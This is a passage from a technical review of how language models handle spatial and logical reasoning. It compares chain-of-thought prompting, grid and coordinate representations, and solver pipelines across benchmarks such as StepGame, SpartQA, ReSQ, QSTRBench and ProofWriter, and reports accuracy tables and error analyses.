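Khalid and colleagues also trained several models on tens of thousands of smaller problems. Scores rose, partly because the models learned a shortcut. If every link on a route except one is "equal", the remaining link gives the answer. On RCC-8 problems with two nine-step routes, a trained version of Qwen2.5-14B got all ten cases right where the answer was "equal", but none of the 17 where one region was inside another without touching its edge. Neuro-symbolic systems scored close to 100% on the same kind of problem, even though they had to learn the composition table from examples.

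That comparison may favour the neuro-symbolic systems. In *When No Paths Lead to Rome*, Das, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks of this kind assume all reasoning about relations can be reduced to composing them along paths. Several recent systems are built on the same assumption, so they do well on these tests but are hard to adapt to other problems. Das and colleagues built NoRA, a benchmark that requires other kinds of inference.

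Training can also produce perfect scores on a narrow task. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on a set of compass questions from 4.38% to 100%, higher than much larger models had scored earlier. The larger models had no such training, so the result shows that a small model can learn the task, but not that it reasons better than they do in general.

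*QSTRBench* tests only one composition at a time, so GPT-5.2's perfect score on cardinal directions does not guarantee that it could combine several routes. The o3-mini results are too old to show whether current models can.

### When a near-miss matters

An answer can differ from the correct list by including an impossible relation or omitting a possible one. Dylla and colleagues explain that an extra relation in a composition table only loses information, because the reasoner fails to exclude an impossible relation. A missing relation, however, can lead to false conclusions, because the reasoner excludes a possible one.

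In the network with two routes from A to C, the route through B allows north-west, west and south-west. If the table wrongly added north to that list, the reasoner would be left with north-west and north, which is less precise but still includes the correct answer. If the table left out north-west, the two routes would have no relation in common. Because no later step can restore the missing relation, the reasoner would report a consistent description as contradictory.

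Counting errors by type is therefore more informative than a single score. The correct answers to *QSTRBench*'s composition questions contain 7,844 relations in total. GPT-5.2 at high effort left out 138 of them per run and added 245 impossible ones. Grok 4, the next best model, left out 331 and added only 76. Grok 4's answers would make a more dangerous table for a reasoner, although it added fewer impossible relations, which look like the worse mistake at first. Most of the weaker models also left out more relations than they added.

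How much an omission matters depends on the use. Someone who wants only one possible arrangement of furniture loses nothing if the model overlooks another. A program checking that a robot can't enter a forbidden area needs the complete list of possible relations, because leaving out "partially overlapping" could make a dangerous route look safe. Including an extra relation would at worst make the robot take a detour.

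Symbolic tools avoid both mistakes by storing the exact tables. According to Cohn and Blackwell, two of these tools, GQR and SparQ, would score 100% on *QSTRBench* if given perfect translations of the questions. That score would be unsurprising because most of the benchmark's official answers come from the tables in these tools. For a well-known calculus, there is little reason to have a language model rederive the table entries.

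A model would be more useful for a new calculus, whose composition table people usually have to derive by hand. Cohn and Blackwell gave this as one of their reasons for testing models in 2024. RCC-22 is the closest test of this use. GPT-5.2 averaged 78% on it, but answered only 67% of the questions correctly in all three runs. Repeating a question can expose entries where the model's answers vary, but it won't reliably expose other errors, because the model got some groups of RCC-22 compositions wrong every time.

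## Written grids and coordinates in place of sentences

Another way to help a language model is to replace the sentences with symbols, coordinates or a grid drawn in text, while still letting the model answer the question itself. Researchers have tried this since 2023, sometimes with large gains. It matters who fills in the grid, because placing the objects on it already requires combining the relations between them.

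### Symbols and sketches

In *Chain-of-Symbol Prompting for Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2023) kept the few-shot chain-of-thought prompt but shortened the worked steps. They had a model write out solutions, corrected them by hand, and replaced each spatial phrase with a symbol, so that a stack of bricks with C on top became something like C/B/A. Given these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote its own steps in the same style.

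In one of the paper's tasks, the model must list, in order, the bricks to pick up to reach a particular one. With a single stack and shuffled labels, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 92.6% after five examples in symbols and 75.1% after the same five in words. The paper's headline gain, from 31.8% to 92.6%, compares symbols with a prompt that had no examples. When bricks also stood in front of one another, the scores with shuffled labels fell to 23.5% with symbols and 21.8% with words. Without shuffling, symbols raised the score in this harder layout from 25.0% with words to 60.7%.

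*Mind's Eye of LLMs* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduces Visualization-of-Thought, a method that gives the model the instruction "Visualize the state after each reasoning step". GPT-4 responds by drawing small grids of characters between its sentences. On a puzzle about fitting shapes into a rectangle, it scored 64% with this method, compared with 54% with ordinary chain-of-thought.

Wu and colleagues checked the final drawing in two tasks, and only about a quarter of the drawings matched the true state. Drawing also gave no benefit on a ring of 12 places, where adding clockwise steps and subtracting counterclockwise ones is enough to solve the task. A follow-up, *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (2025), replaced the text drawings with generated images.

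### One story in four forms

Rajpal and colleagues gave the model finished grids for StepGame, rather than having it draw them, and tested whether it answered better. One of their stories, with slightly simplified wording, is "P is to the lower right of V. E is above V. X is to the lower left of P. Y is to the upper left of C. Y is to the right of X. Where is E in relation to Y?"

The first form is this text. The second is a list of *relation triples*, each giving two objects and the relation between them:

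```
(P, lower-right, V)   (E, above, V)   (X, lower-left, P)
(Y, upper-left, C)    (Y, right, X)
```

The third form gives each object's coordinates. With V at the origin and y growing upward, they are E (0,1), V (0,0), P (1,−1), X (0,−2), Y (1,−2) and C (2,−3). The fourth is a grid:

```
        Col 1   Col 2   Col 3
Row 1   E       -       -
Row 2   V       -       -
Row 3   -       P       -
Row 4   X       Y       -
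Row 5   -       -       C
```

A *pruned* grid keeps only the objects that the model selects as relevant to the question. In this example they are E and Y, so the grid has two rows and two columns, with E in the upper left corner and Y in the lower right.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered "above" when given the text, missing the horizontal part of the relation. It gave the correct answer, "upper left", when given either grid.

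The table gives average StepGame scores over all ten values of k. Llama and Qwen answered 5,000 questions in each form, and GPT-5.1 answered 1,250.

| What the model reads | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 44.7% | 67.0% | 74.3% |
| Relation triples | 42.1% | 60.6% | 64.5% |
| Coordinates of all objects | 73.7% | 75.6% | 87.0% |
| Coordinates, pruned | 82.3% | 81.6% | 87.2% |
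| Full grid | 76.7% | 84.6% | 87.8% |
| Pruned grid | 86.7% | 84.1% | 88.1% |

Pruning the grid raised Llama's score by ten points and made almost no difference to the other two models. Pruning the coordinates raised Llama's score by about nine points and Qwen's by six.

The averages don't show the effect of length. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 99% at k = 1 to 58% at k = 10 on text, and from 92% to 84% with the pruned grid. The grid did worse on a single sentence because there is nothing to combine, and turning the sentence into a triple only adds a chance of error.

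### Who does the composing

If formal notation were what helped, the triples should have helped too. They lowered every model's score instead. Some of that loss came from mistakes in extracting the triples, so Rajpal and colleagues also tested two models on error-free relations:

| Built from error-free relations | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Relation triples | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| Full grid | 88.9% | 100% |
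| Pruned grid | 97.2% | 99.5% |

Llama scored the same with perfect triples as with plain text, and Qwen scored only five points higher. When the same relations were arranged on a grid, Qwen scored 100%.

On StepGame, ordinary programs combine the relations by arranging the objects on a grid. The language model first extracts the relations from the story as triples. A Python program then assigns each object a row and column. For the coordinates, a solver written in the logic programming language Prolog finds positions that satisfy all the relations at once. These programs also contain the rule that every move is one square long, which is not in the story or the triples. The language model then only has to compare two positions.

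On StepGame, the approach of Rajpal and colleagues is partly neuro-symbolic, although they contrast it with methods that need an external solver. It differs from the pipeline of Yang and colleagues mainly in its last step, where a language model reads off the answer that a line of code could have computed.

That last step can go wrong. In another story, L was in row 2, column 2 of the grid, and T was further down in column 3. Qwen3-8B misread T's column as 2 and answered "above" instead of "upper left". Given a pruned grid with only L and T, it reversed the two rows and answered "lower left".

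Most of the remaining errors came from extraction. GPT-3 with an ASP solver had scored almost 100% on the corrected StepGame, perhaps because its translation prompt explained the odd wordings in detail.

The extraction results support translating one sentence at a time, as Yang and colleagues did, unlike McPheat and colleagues. When Qwen3-32B extracted all the relations from a story in one pass, its F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrong relations, was 69.0 out of 100. Going sentence by sentence raised it to 94.3.

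*Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar comparison with an older model. On StepGame at k = 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 19.3% with chain-of-thought. The score rose to 28.8% when the method first extracted the relations and found the path between the two objects, but left the reasoning to the model. It rose to 66.0% when symbolic reasoning replaced the model's.

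### Drawing a grid and reading one

In *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested drawing a grid separately from using one. They wrote stories with up to eight objects and had models answer from the text alone, draw a grid before answering, or answer from the text and a correct grid.

| Model | Text only | Draws a grid first | Text and a correct grid |
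|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0% | 66.6% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8% | 83.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.3% | 91.9% | 97.0% |

Every model did better when it was given a correct grid, but none improved when it had to draw the grid itself before answering. GPT-4.1's drawings showed only about half of the stated relations correctly. GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model, drew 43% of the relations correctly but still answered 92% of the questions correctly, so it can't have been relying much on its drawing.

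Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B on 4,000 examples of turning descriptions into grids. Its StepGame score rose from 54.9% to 64.8%, even though it answered from the text alone, without drawing grids. Training it instead to describe finished grids lowered the score by 6.1 points. They conclude that learning to build layouts gives a model spatial understanding that carries over to other tasks.

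The StepGame result fits that conclusion, but it comes from one model. On another benchmark, SpartQA, both kinds of training raised the score by more than 43 points. Because both gains were so large, they may partly reflect something simpler, such as learning to answer in the expected form.

A grid isn't the best form for every spatial question. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on finding the shortest path through small mazes. Prompted to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of five-by-five mazes when they were given as lists of connected cells, but only 34% when they were given as grids of characters. In *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025), rewriting a grid of letters as coordinates did not significantly improve performance on a word search.

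The maze result makes sense if the most useful format is the one that leaves the model the least to work out. A grid gives positions directly, and those are what a question about direction depends on. But to find a route through a grid, the model has to work out which cells connect before it can search.

### GPT-5.1 ran without reasoning

Rajpal and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 with its reasoning effort set to "none", which makes it behave like a model without reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025). OpenAI recommends higher settings for complex tasks. GPT-5.1's fall from 99% to 58% is therefore not strong evidence that recent reasoning models can't follow a long chain.

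"None" is also the default, which may explain GPT-5.1's very short answers and low score on *QSTRBench*.

So the 58% came from a capable model that had little chance to reason. A prompt that guided it through tree-of-thoughts and chain-of-thought raised its average from 74.3% to 86.0%, without a program to place the objects. That is only two points below the score with the pruned grid.

Qwen3-32B did run in reasoning mode, and its text score still fell from 94% at k = 1 to 50% at k = 10. This is better evidence that written reasoning doesn't remove the decline, but it covers only a mid-sized open model from 2025. The study has no text score for a leading model with reasoning turned on.

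### Choosing between text and grid

Text works better for some questions and the grid for others. In a sample of 250 questions, GPT-5.1 got 51 right only with the grid and 20 right only with the text, so Rajpal and colleagues designed a rule to choose between them. The model first answers from the text and names the sentences that support its answer. The rule keeps this answer only if it seems trustworthy and the question seems simple.

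Trustworthiness is T = 0.6F + 0.4P, where both parts range from 0 to 1:

- F, or *faithfulness*, is the average of two pass-or-fail tests. The model must give the same answer when it sees only the supporting sentences, and it must reply "don't know" when those sentences are missing.
- P, or *plausibility*, is the average of two consistency scores. One measures how often the answer stays the same when another model rewords the sentences, and the other whether the model gives the opposite relation when the question swaps the two objects.

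A separate complexity score, C, combines features such as the length of the chain, the share of irrelevant sentences and the difficulty of the wording. If T is below one threshold or C reaches another, the question goes to the grid. Rajpal and colleagues tuned the thresholds for each model and dataset.

On StepGame, the threshold for T was 0.75 or 0.95, depending on the model. An answer that fails one of the two faithfulness tests has F = 0.5, so T can be at most 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which is below both thresholds. Failing either test was therefore enough to send a question to the grid, so the program could skip the remaining checks.

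| StepGame | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, always grid | 82.8% | 84.0% | 83.6% |
| Score, with switching | 83.6% | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| Questions sent to the grid | 79% | 70% | 80% |
| Tokens per question, text only | 272 | 2,012 | 249 |
| Tokens per question, always grid | 15,472 | 19,218 | 15,727 |
| Tokens per question, with switching | 15,928 | 19,137 | 17,399 |

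Switching raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points over always using the grid, which for GPT-5.1 means eight questions out of 500. It saved almost no tokens, because the checks used thousands, and for GPT-5.1 it raised the total by 11%. On SpaRTUN, a benchmark with more varied language, where building a grid takes more tokens, switching reduced the total by between 6% and 12%.

A rule that always picked whichever form gave the right answer would have brought GPT-5.1 to 91.6%. The checks find many of the questions where the text answer is wrong, but they don't test whether the grid is right.

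The main comparison is also uneven because the grid route used about 60 times as many tokens as GPT-5.1's answers from text. Many of the grid route's tokens were probably instructions and examples repeated for each sentence, not reasoning. Still, a fairer test would let GPT-5.1 use a similar number of tokens to reason about the original story, and Rajpal and colleagues didn't run one.

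## Descriptions in freer language

A StepGame sentence names two letters and gives one relation between them. Ordinary descriptions refer to things as "it" or "the other box", pack several relations into one sentence and leave out whatever the writer takes for granted. On such texts, solver pipelines lose most of their lead over language models used alone, and one pipeline did worse than guessing on descriptions of real photographs.

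### Shapes, boxes and photographs

*SPARTQA* (Mirzaee, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues, 2021) starts from pictures of three square blocks with coloured shapes inside. In one story, block A contains black square number two, a blue square below it, and black square number one at the bottom, touching the edge. One question asks whether some square below number two is above all the medium black squares that touch the bottom edge of a block. The reader has to find the squares below number two and then compare them with every medium black square at a bottom edge. The answer is yes, because the blue square qualifies.

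A program generated about 139,000 such questions. Two students wrote 1,100 more by hand, spending 45 to 60 minutes on each story and its questions. Experts correctly answered 92% of a sample of the handwritten questions.

SpartQA also allows the answer "don't know". Suppose a circle is above a triangle and a square is to the left of the triangle. In SpartQA, "above" doesn't mean directly above, so the square could be on either side of the circle. In StepGame's grid, the square would be to the lower left of the circle.

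*Transfer Learning with Synthetic Corpora for Spatial Role Labeling and Reasoning* (Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi, 2022) introduced SpaRTUN, an extension with more relations. In one of its stories, box one "has" box two, and box two "covers" an orange apple. The apple's official relation to box one is NTPP, the RCC-8 relation for being inside without touching the edge. That answer depends on definitions few readers would guess. In SpaRTUN, "has" means that the inner object doesn't touch the edge of the outer one, and "covers" means that it does.

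Li and colleagues object that these stories present facts in random order and use clumsy names such as "medium orange apple number two". One story introduces boxes one and two and later adds "In box two there is this box", where "this box" must mean box one. Much of the difficulty is working out which object a phrase refers to.

ReSQ, from the same 2022 paper as SpaRTUN, uses descriptions that people wrote of real photographs. In one, a grey car is parked in front of a grey house with plants on the balcony, and the question is whether the plants are behind the car. Answering it requires knowing that a balcony is part of a house. Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Neuro-symbolic Training for Spatial Reasoning over Natural Language*, report that annotators could assign one or two reasoning steps to only 36% of the test questions. The rest depend more on common sense, and their steps were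 hard to count.

### Rooms with more than one possible layout

Li and colleagues built RoomSpace in 2024 to get more natural stories, using simulated furnished rooms. In one kitchen, the fridge is in the north-east, the counter in the north-west, the dining table in the centre and a shelving unit in the south-west. The reader stands at a door in the south wall, looking in, and the question is whether the fridge could be behind the shelving unit.

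The official answer is no, because "in front" means farther north in this benchmark. Many English speakers would say the opposite, since the fridge is farther away from them than the shelves. ReSQ's car is "in front of" the house in that everyday sense. A careful reader can work out the benchmark's convention from other sentences in the kitchen story that use the phrase the same way, but it is another convention on which a model could lose marks.

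A RoomSpace story gives only some of the relations, so several layouts can fit it. If a desk and a lamp are both north-east of a bed, the lamp could be in any direction from the desk. The benchmark therefore accepts any answer that could be true. To check an answer, a program adds it to the facts in the story and searches for grid positions that satisfy all of them. Giving one possible answer is easier than the tests on formal calculi, where the model has to list every possibility.

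The grid can cause errors. When stories included distances, the checker failed to find a valid layout more often on a 9×9 grid than on a 12×12 one. The facts came from simulated rooms, so a valid layout always existed, but the coarser grid sometimes could not fit it.

Li and colleagues tested three GPT models on 100 rooms, and GPT-4 did best. Accuracy fell as the number of objects rose from three to seven. It generally rose when the story gave more of the relations between objects, even though this made the text longer. The extra relations probably provide shorter routes to the answer. Models also did worse when the story placed furniture by compass direction and the question used "front" and "behind". Li and colleagues tested the models only on yes-or-no questions, not on the open questions, for which the checker matters most.

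### Separate modules for extraction and reasoning

Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi (2023), in *Disentangling Extraction and Reasoning in Multi-hop Spatial Reasoning*, built a pipeline called PistaQ. Its extraction modules use BERT, a small language model from 2018, which the researchers trained on annotated text. One module finds the phrases for objects and relations, and another identifies which of them form a fact. A third handles *coreference* by matching phrases that refer to the same thing, such as "a grey car" and "the car". A Prolog program then applies spatial rules.

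For the photograph of the car, the modules extract two facts: the car is in front of the house, and the house contains the plants. By one rule, whatever is in front of a container is also in front of its contents, so the car is in front of the plants. Reversing that relation puts the plants behind the car, so the answer is yes.

Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi, in *Dual-Phase Models for Extracting Information and Symbolic Reasoning*, a shorter account of the work, give these scores for yes-or-no questions:

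| | BERT alone | GPT-3.5, chain-of-thought | PistaQ | Same solver, perfect extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpartQA, generated | 84.9% | – | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| SpaRTUN | 91.8% | – | 96.4% | 99.1% |
| SpartQA, handwritten | 51.7% | 62.9% | 75.5% | 79.7% |
| ReSQ | 57.4% | 67.1% | 47.2% | – |

On the handwritten SpartQA questions, a fifth of the answers were wrong even with perfect extraction. Those errors must have come from the rules or from matching phrases in the question to objects in the story.

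On ReSQ, PistaQ scored below the 50.2% that comes from always giving the more common answer, while people scored 90.4%. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi blame extraction errors and the lack of common sense in the rules. Prolog answers "no" whenever it can't derive a relation, so either problem can produce a "no" when the correct answer is "yes".

They also built a neural network that has separate layers for extraction and reasoning and needs no solver when it answers questions. With extra training on SpaRTUN, it scored 69.5% on ReSQ, the highest score among their systems, but only 47.0% on the handwritten SpartQA questions.

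### Returning errors to the model

PistaQ gets only one attempt at extraction, but Wang, Sun and Kuhn (2024), in *Dspy-based Neural-Symbolic Pipeline to Enhance Spatial Reasoning in LLMs*, let a language model revise its work. They used DSPy, a Python framework for building programs from language model calls. The model writes the facts and the query as an answer set program and adds rules, and the solver clingo runs the program. If the run fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, for up to three rounds total.

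Logic notation suits quantifiers well. The question "What block has all the black objects inside of it?" becomes:

```
query(Block) :- block(Block),
    not object(_, _, black, _, Other) : block(Other), Other != Block.
```

This query selects a block if no other block contains a black object, with `_` standing for any value. The solver always checks every object in its facts, but the query can return a wrong answer if the model left out a black object in another block.

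Wang and colleagues compared the pipeline with two kinds of prompt. One asked for the answer directly, and the other, "Facts+Rules", had the model write down the facts and apply spatial rules without a solver.

| | DeepSeek | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4.0 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepGame, direct | 31.3% | 29.3% | 29.9% |
| StepGame, Facts+Rules | 44.9% | 47.0% | 47.6% |
| StepGame, solver | 87.7% | 75.6% | 80.8% |
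| SpartQA, direct | 59.8% | 55.2% | 55.5% |
| SpartQA, Facts+Rules | 66.4% | 63.9% | 58.6% |
| SpartQA, solver | 67.2% | 69.4% | 70.3% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the StepGame questions still had faulty labels, so DeepSeek's 87.7% was close to the highest score possible. The SpartQA test had only 220 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about six points.

Much of the SpartQA result depended on repairing the models' programs. Only 34% to 46% of the first programs ran. After two rounds of feedback, 73% to 80% ran, and accuracy rose from 24–42% to about 71% for all three models. Most of the improvement came in the first round.

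Wang and colleagues sorted the pipeline's failures into four types:

| Failure | Share | Visible without knowing the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 31% | Yes |
| Names or variables that don't match the facts | 23% | Usually |
| Program runs but returns nothing | 28% | Yes |
| Program runs and returns a wrong answer | 18% | No |

An error message can prompt a repair in the first two cases. An empty result shows that something is missing but not what, and a model that has to produce some result might add a fact the story doesn't support. In the last case, the loop gets no sign that a repair is needed, because a program with a wrong fact can run without errors.

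### Training with a penalty for broken rules

Premsri and Kordjamshidi used spatial rules only during training, so that the model could later answer straight from the text. Their training stories came from SpaRTUN, which includes the reasoning steps behind each answer. In one example, white is above orange and red is above white. It follows that orange is below white and white is below red, so orange is below red. During training, the model has to judge each of these statements, not just the final one.

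Its judgements are probabilities, so a rule can be partly broken. If the model gives "white is above orange" a probability of 0.9 and "orange is below white" only 0.6, the rule linking them holds to degree 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. If a rule has two conditions, their probabilities are multiplied: at 0.9 and 0.8, the conclusion should get at least 0.72. The quantity that training minimises is

L = L_task + Σ λₖhₖ

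where L_task is the usual penalty for wrong answers, hₖ measures how badly the model breaks rule k, and λₖ is the weight of that rule, which they set to 1.

The rules don't have to cover everything, which is an advantage over a solver, but the gains were small. On StepGame questions with ten relations, BERT scored 28.2% after training on StepGame alone and 40.1% when it had trained on SpaRTUN first. Adding the penalty raised this to 44.1%, so most of the improvement came from the extra data. The penalty slightly lowered scores on questions with three to five relations. GPT-3 with a solver had scored 88.3% on questions with ten relations.

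On ReSQ, the penalty raised the score of Flan-T5, another small model, from 62.3% to 64.4%. This gain of 13 questions out of 610 could be chance. GPT-4 scored 77.0% without any examples.

### Why extraction is the bottleneck

Rajpal and colleagues measured extraction separately in 2026. Their three models had F1 scores of 94.3 to 95.0 on StepGame but only 77.5 to 87.5 on SpaRTUN. Errors accumulate here too, so a model that extracts each fact correctly 87.5% of the time would get all the facts right for only 67% of questions that depend on three.

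Coreference is a large part of the problem. Qwen3-32B's F1 on SpaRTUN was 60.0 when it extracted relations from a whole story at once. It rose to 80.3 when the model processed the story sentence by sentence, then went over each sentence again with the two before it and the relations found so far. When Qwen was given error-free relations arranged on a grid, its accuracy on SpaRTUN questions rose from about 75% to 89%. Llama 3.1 70B improved only from 60% to 65%, so it had other difficulties with these questions.

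A wrong fact does more damage in a solver pipeline than in a model that reads the text, because the solver has no access to the original sentence. One ReSQ description mentions two single beds and "a picture on the wall above the beds". The question is whether the beds are below the picture. PistaQ's extractor treated "a picture" and "the beds" as the same object, so one of its queries was whether that object was below itself. The solver correctly found that it wasn't, so PistaQ answered no. When GPT-3.5 did the extraction, the same solver answered yes.

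A model with the text in front of it can read that the picture is above the beds. The repair loop wouldn't have caught PistaQ's mistake, because the program ran without errors. A check that the question concerns two different objects would have caught it, but a programmer would have to think of it in advance.

A language model that reads the text directly can also miss a relation the text leaves unstated. Another description mentions a house "with red rooftiles", and the question is whether the house is below the rooftiles. Qwen3-32B answered no from the text, apparently because it treated the house and its tiles as one object. No sentence states the relation, so a solver could derive it only if someone had written a rule about roofs.

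### How much of the solver's lead remains

Wang and colleagues' comparison of the solver with Facts+Rules provides the cleanest estimate, since both methods give the model spatial rules. The solver led by 29 to 43 percentage points on StepGame and by 1 to 12 on SpartQA. The smaller lead on SpartQA comes partly from its shorter chains, which leave a solver less to do, and not only from its freer language.

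On ReSQ the order reversed, and PistaQ scored 20 points below GPT-3.5. PistaQ used a much weaker language model to extract facts, so the result doesn't fairly test what a solver could do with a good translator. A current model would extract far more of the facts, but the solver's rules would still lack common-sense knowledge. Language models have also improved without a solver. GPT-5.1, with reasoning turned off, answered 82.6% of ReSQ's questions correctly from the text alone.

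## Deduction from stated rules, with and without a prover

Solver pipelines had a large lead on grid stories but a much smaller one on freer descriptions. Researchers have made the same comparison on problems without geometry, where a text gives facts and general rules and the reader must judge whether a further statement follows from them. If language models are generally weak at combining many steps, that weakness should appear here too.

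### Is Bob green?

Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, discuss a typical problem from ProofWriter, a benchmark of computer-generated puzzles. The reader must decide whether "Bob is green" is true, false or unknown. These are the sentences that matter, slightly reworded, with their translations into *first-order logic*:

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Bob is cold. | Cold(bob) |
| Bob is red. | Red(bob) |
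| Anyone cold is smart. | ∀x (Cold(x) → Smart(x)) |
| Anyone smart is furry. | ∀x (Smart(x) → Furry(x)) |
| Anyone both furry and red is big. | ∀x (Furry(x) ∧ Red(x) → Big(x)) |
| Anyone big is kind. | ∀x (Big(x) → Kind(x)) |
| Nobody both kind and big is green. | ∀x (Kind(x) ∧ Big(x) → ¬Green(x)) |

Cold, Red and the others are *predicates*, which name properties or relations. The *quantifier* ∀x means "for every x", → means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

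Bob is cold, so he is smart and therefore furry. Because he is furry and red, he is big, which makes him kind. Because he is kind and big, he isn't green, so the statement is false. The proof takes five steps and doesn't need seven of the problem's sentences. Unlike a step in a StepGame chain, a step here can depend on two earlier results, as "big" depends on "furry" and "red".

A *theorem prover* is a solver for such formulas. Prover9, which several of these systems use, works by contradiction. To prove that Bob isn't green, it assumes that he is and combines this assumption with the other formulas until it reaches a contradiction. In a typical pipeline, the prover searches for a proof of the statement and a proof of its negation. The answer is "true" if it finds the first, "false" if it finds the second, and "unknown" (or "uncertain") if it finds neither. The search may never end, so pipelines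 stop it after a fixed time.

### Two systems from 2023

In *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates the problem for a solver, which works out the answer. If the solver reports an error, the model uses the message to try to correct its translation. Each type of problem has its own solver, and one type is close to a spatial story. For example, "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes blue > yellow, where each book has a position from 1 to 5. Over five datasets, Pan and colleagues report an average improvement of 39.2% over direct answers and 18.4% over chain-of-thought.

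*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compensates for bad translations by having the model translate each problem ten times, running Prover9 on every version it can parse, and taking the most common answer. On ProofWriter, this brought GPT-4 to 98.3%, 26 points higher than with chain-of-thought. GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought did no better than guessing on proofs of two or more steps, but with the prover it was nearly perfect on proofs of up to five steps, the longest in the test.

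When the models translated a ProofWriter problem into formulas and then judged the statement themselves, without the prover, they did no better than when they answered directly. Rajpal and colleagues found something similar on StepGame, where relation triples helped only after a program had arranged them on a grid.

The prover's advantage disappeared for GPT-4 on FOLIO, a set of problems that experts wrote in more natural language. After removing 22 faulty problems, Olausson and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 72.5% with the prover and 75.3% with chain-of-thought. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the two methods made different mistakes.

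When the prover failed, it was usually because the translation had left something out. In one problem, any person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. The translation never stated that Harry is a person, so the prover couldn't derive that he gained knowledge. In another, GPT-4 turned "Nazi German politician" into a single predicate, so the prover couldn't derive that the man was German.

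With chain-of-thought, GPT-4 drew conclusions that didn't follow. It wrote that there was no evidence that platypuses are reptiles and then answered "false" instead of "uncertain". It also reversed rules, inferring A from B when it was given only that A implies B. The prover missed more of the statements that were true or false, but its "true" and "false" answers were more often correct.

### Up to five steps, and up to seventeen

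Repairs and votes improve a pipeline's score but make it hard to tell how much the prover contributes. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) therefore allowed each method a single attempt in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (*Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*). The model either reasoned in writing or translated the problem for a solver. If the translation didn't run, the pipeline's answer was a guess.

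They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 on three benchmarks: ProofWriter, PrOntoQA (which uses invented categories, as in "every jompus is a rompus") and LogicalDeduction (which asks for the order of objects such as books or cars). Every model scored between 96% and 100% with either method. The solver raised accuracy by at most 2.2 points and lowered it by at most 1.0. By then, chain-of-thought was accurate enough that the solver had almost no room to improve on it.

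ProofWriter and PrOntoQA stop at five steps, so Wang and colleagues generated longer problems with the method behind another benchmark, ProverQA. A program builds the proof first, and a language model then turns the formulas into English. There were 300 problems in each band:

| Steps | Chain-of-thought, all | Solver, all | Chain-of-thought, true or false only | Solver, true or false only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
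| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% | 93% | 94% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% | 83% | 85% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% | 67% | 75% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 51% | 63% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% | 36% | 57% |

On the longest problems, the solver pipeline kept 76.7% of the accuracy it had on the shortest, and chain-of-thought kept 62.2%. These are the study's headline figures, and they are ratios rather than accuracy scores.

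The overall scores overstate how well both methods reason. In the longest band, about 40% of the problems have the answer "uncertain", and a model that fails to find a proof will usually answer "uncertain" and get those right. The two right-hand columns leave these problems out, and are calculated from the accuracy that Wang and colleagues report for each answer. On the remaining problems, chain-of-thought accuracy fell from 93% to 36%.

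The formula pᵏ, which described Gemini's translation errors on DecompSR, also fits the solver pipeline here. With p = 0.96 and k in the middle of each band, it gives 94%, 85%, 74%, 63% and 53%. The prover makes no mistakes of its own, so the fit suggests a steady rate of harmful translation errors, about one every 25 steps. Chain-of-thought would need a p of about 0.95 on the shorter problems and 0.94 on the longest. A difference of one or two points per step is barely visible on a five-step benchmark but grows to 21 points by the last band.

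Bad inferences caused only part of the decline in chain-of-thought performance. Wang and colleagues had four language models classify 169 of GPT-5's failures. The models attributed three quarters to reasoning errors, such as misreading a premise or drawing an invalid conclusion. But in five of the 40 failures from the longest band, the written reasoning was empty, cut off or incoherent.

The test may also favour one of the methods. Its texts were converted from formulas, which makes them easier to turn back into formulas, so Wang and colleagues treat the solver's lead as an upper bound. But they also discarded every problem on which a language model reading the text disagreed with the official answer. This guards against garbled wording, but it probably also removed some of the problems that are hardest for chain-of-thought, which would favour that method.

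They added two kinds of distractor to the six- to nine-step problems. Copies of the facts and rules with other people's names had no clear effect on either method. Rules and facts that lead to irrelevant conclusions did more harm. As their number rose, chain-of-thought accuracy fell from 83.0% to 77.0% and the solver pipeline's from 86.7% to 83.7%. Distractors had lowered o4-mini's accuracy by about as much on ordered ten-step DecompSR stories.

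### Training models to work with a solver

Small models often make translation errors that keep the prover from starting. They omit a quantifier, or write Sees(tiger, mouse) in one formula and Sees(mouse) in another, and Prover9 rejects the translation. In January 2026, *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (Thatikonda, Han and colleagues) reported on training four models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to avoid such errors. The training data came from FOLIO and from 15,000 ProofWriter problems, translated by GPT-4o and filtered by a series of checks.

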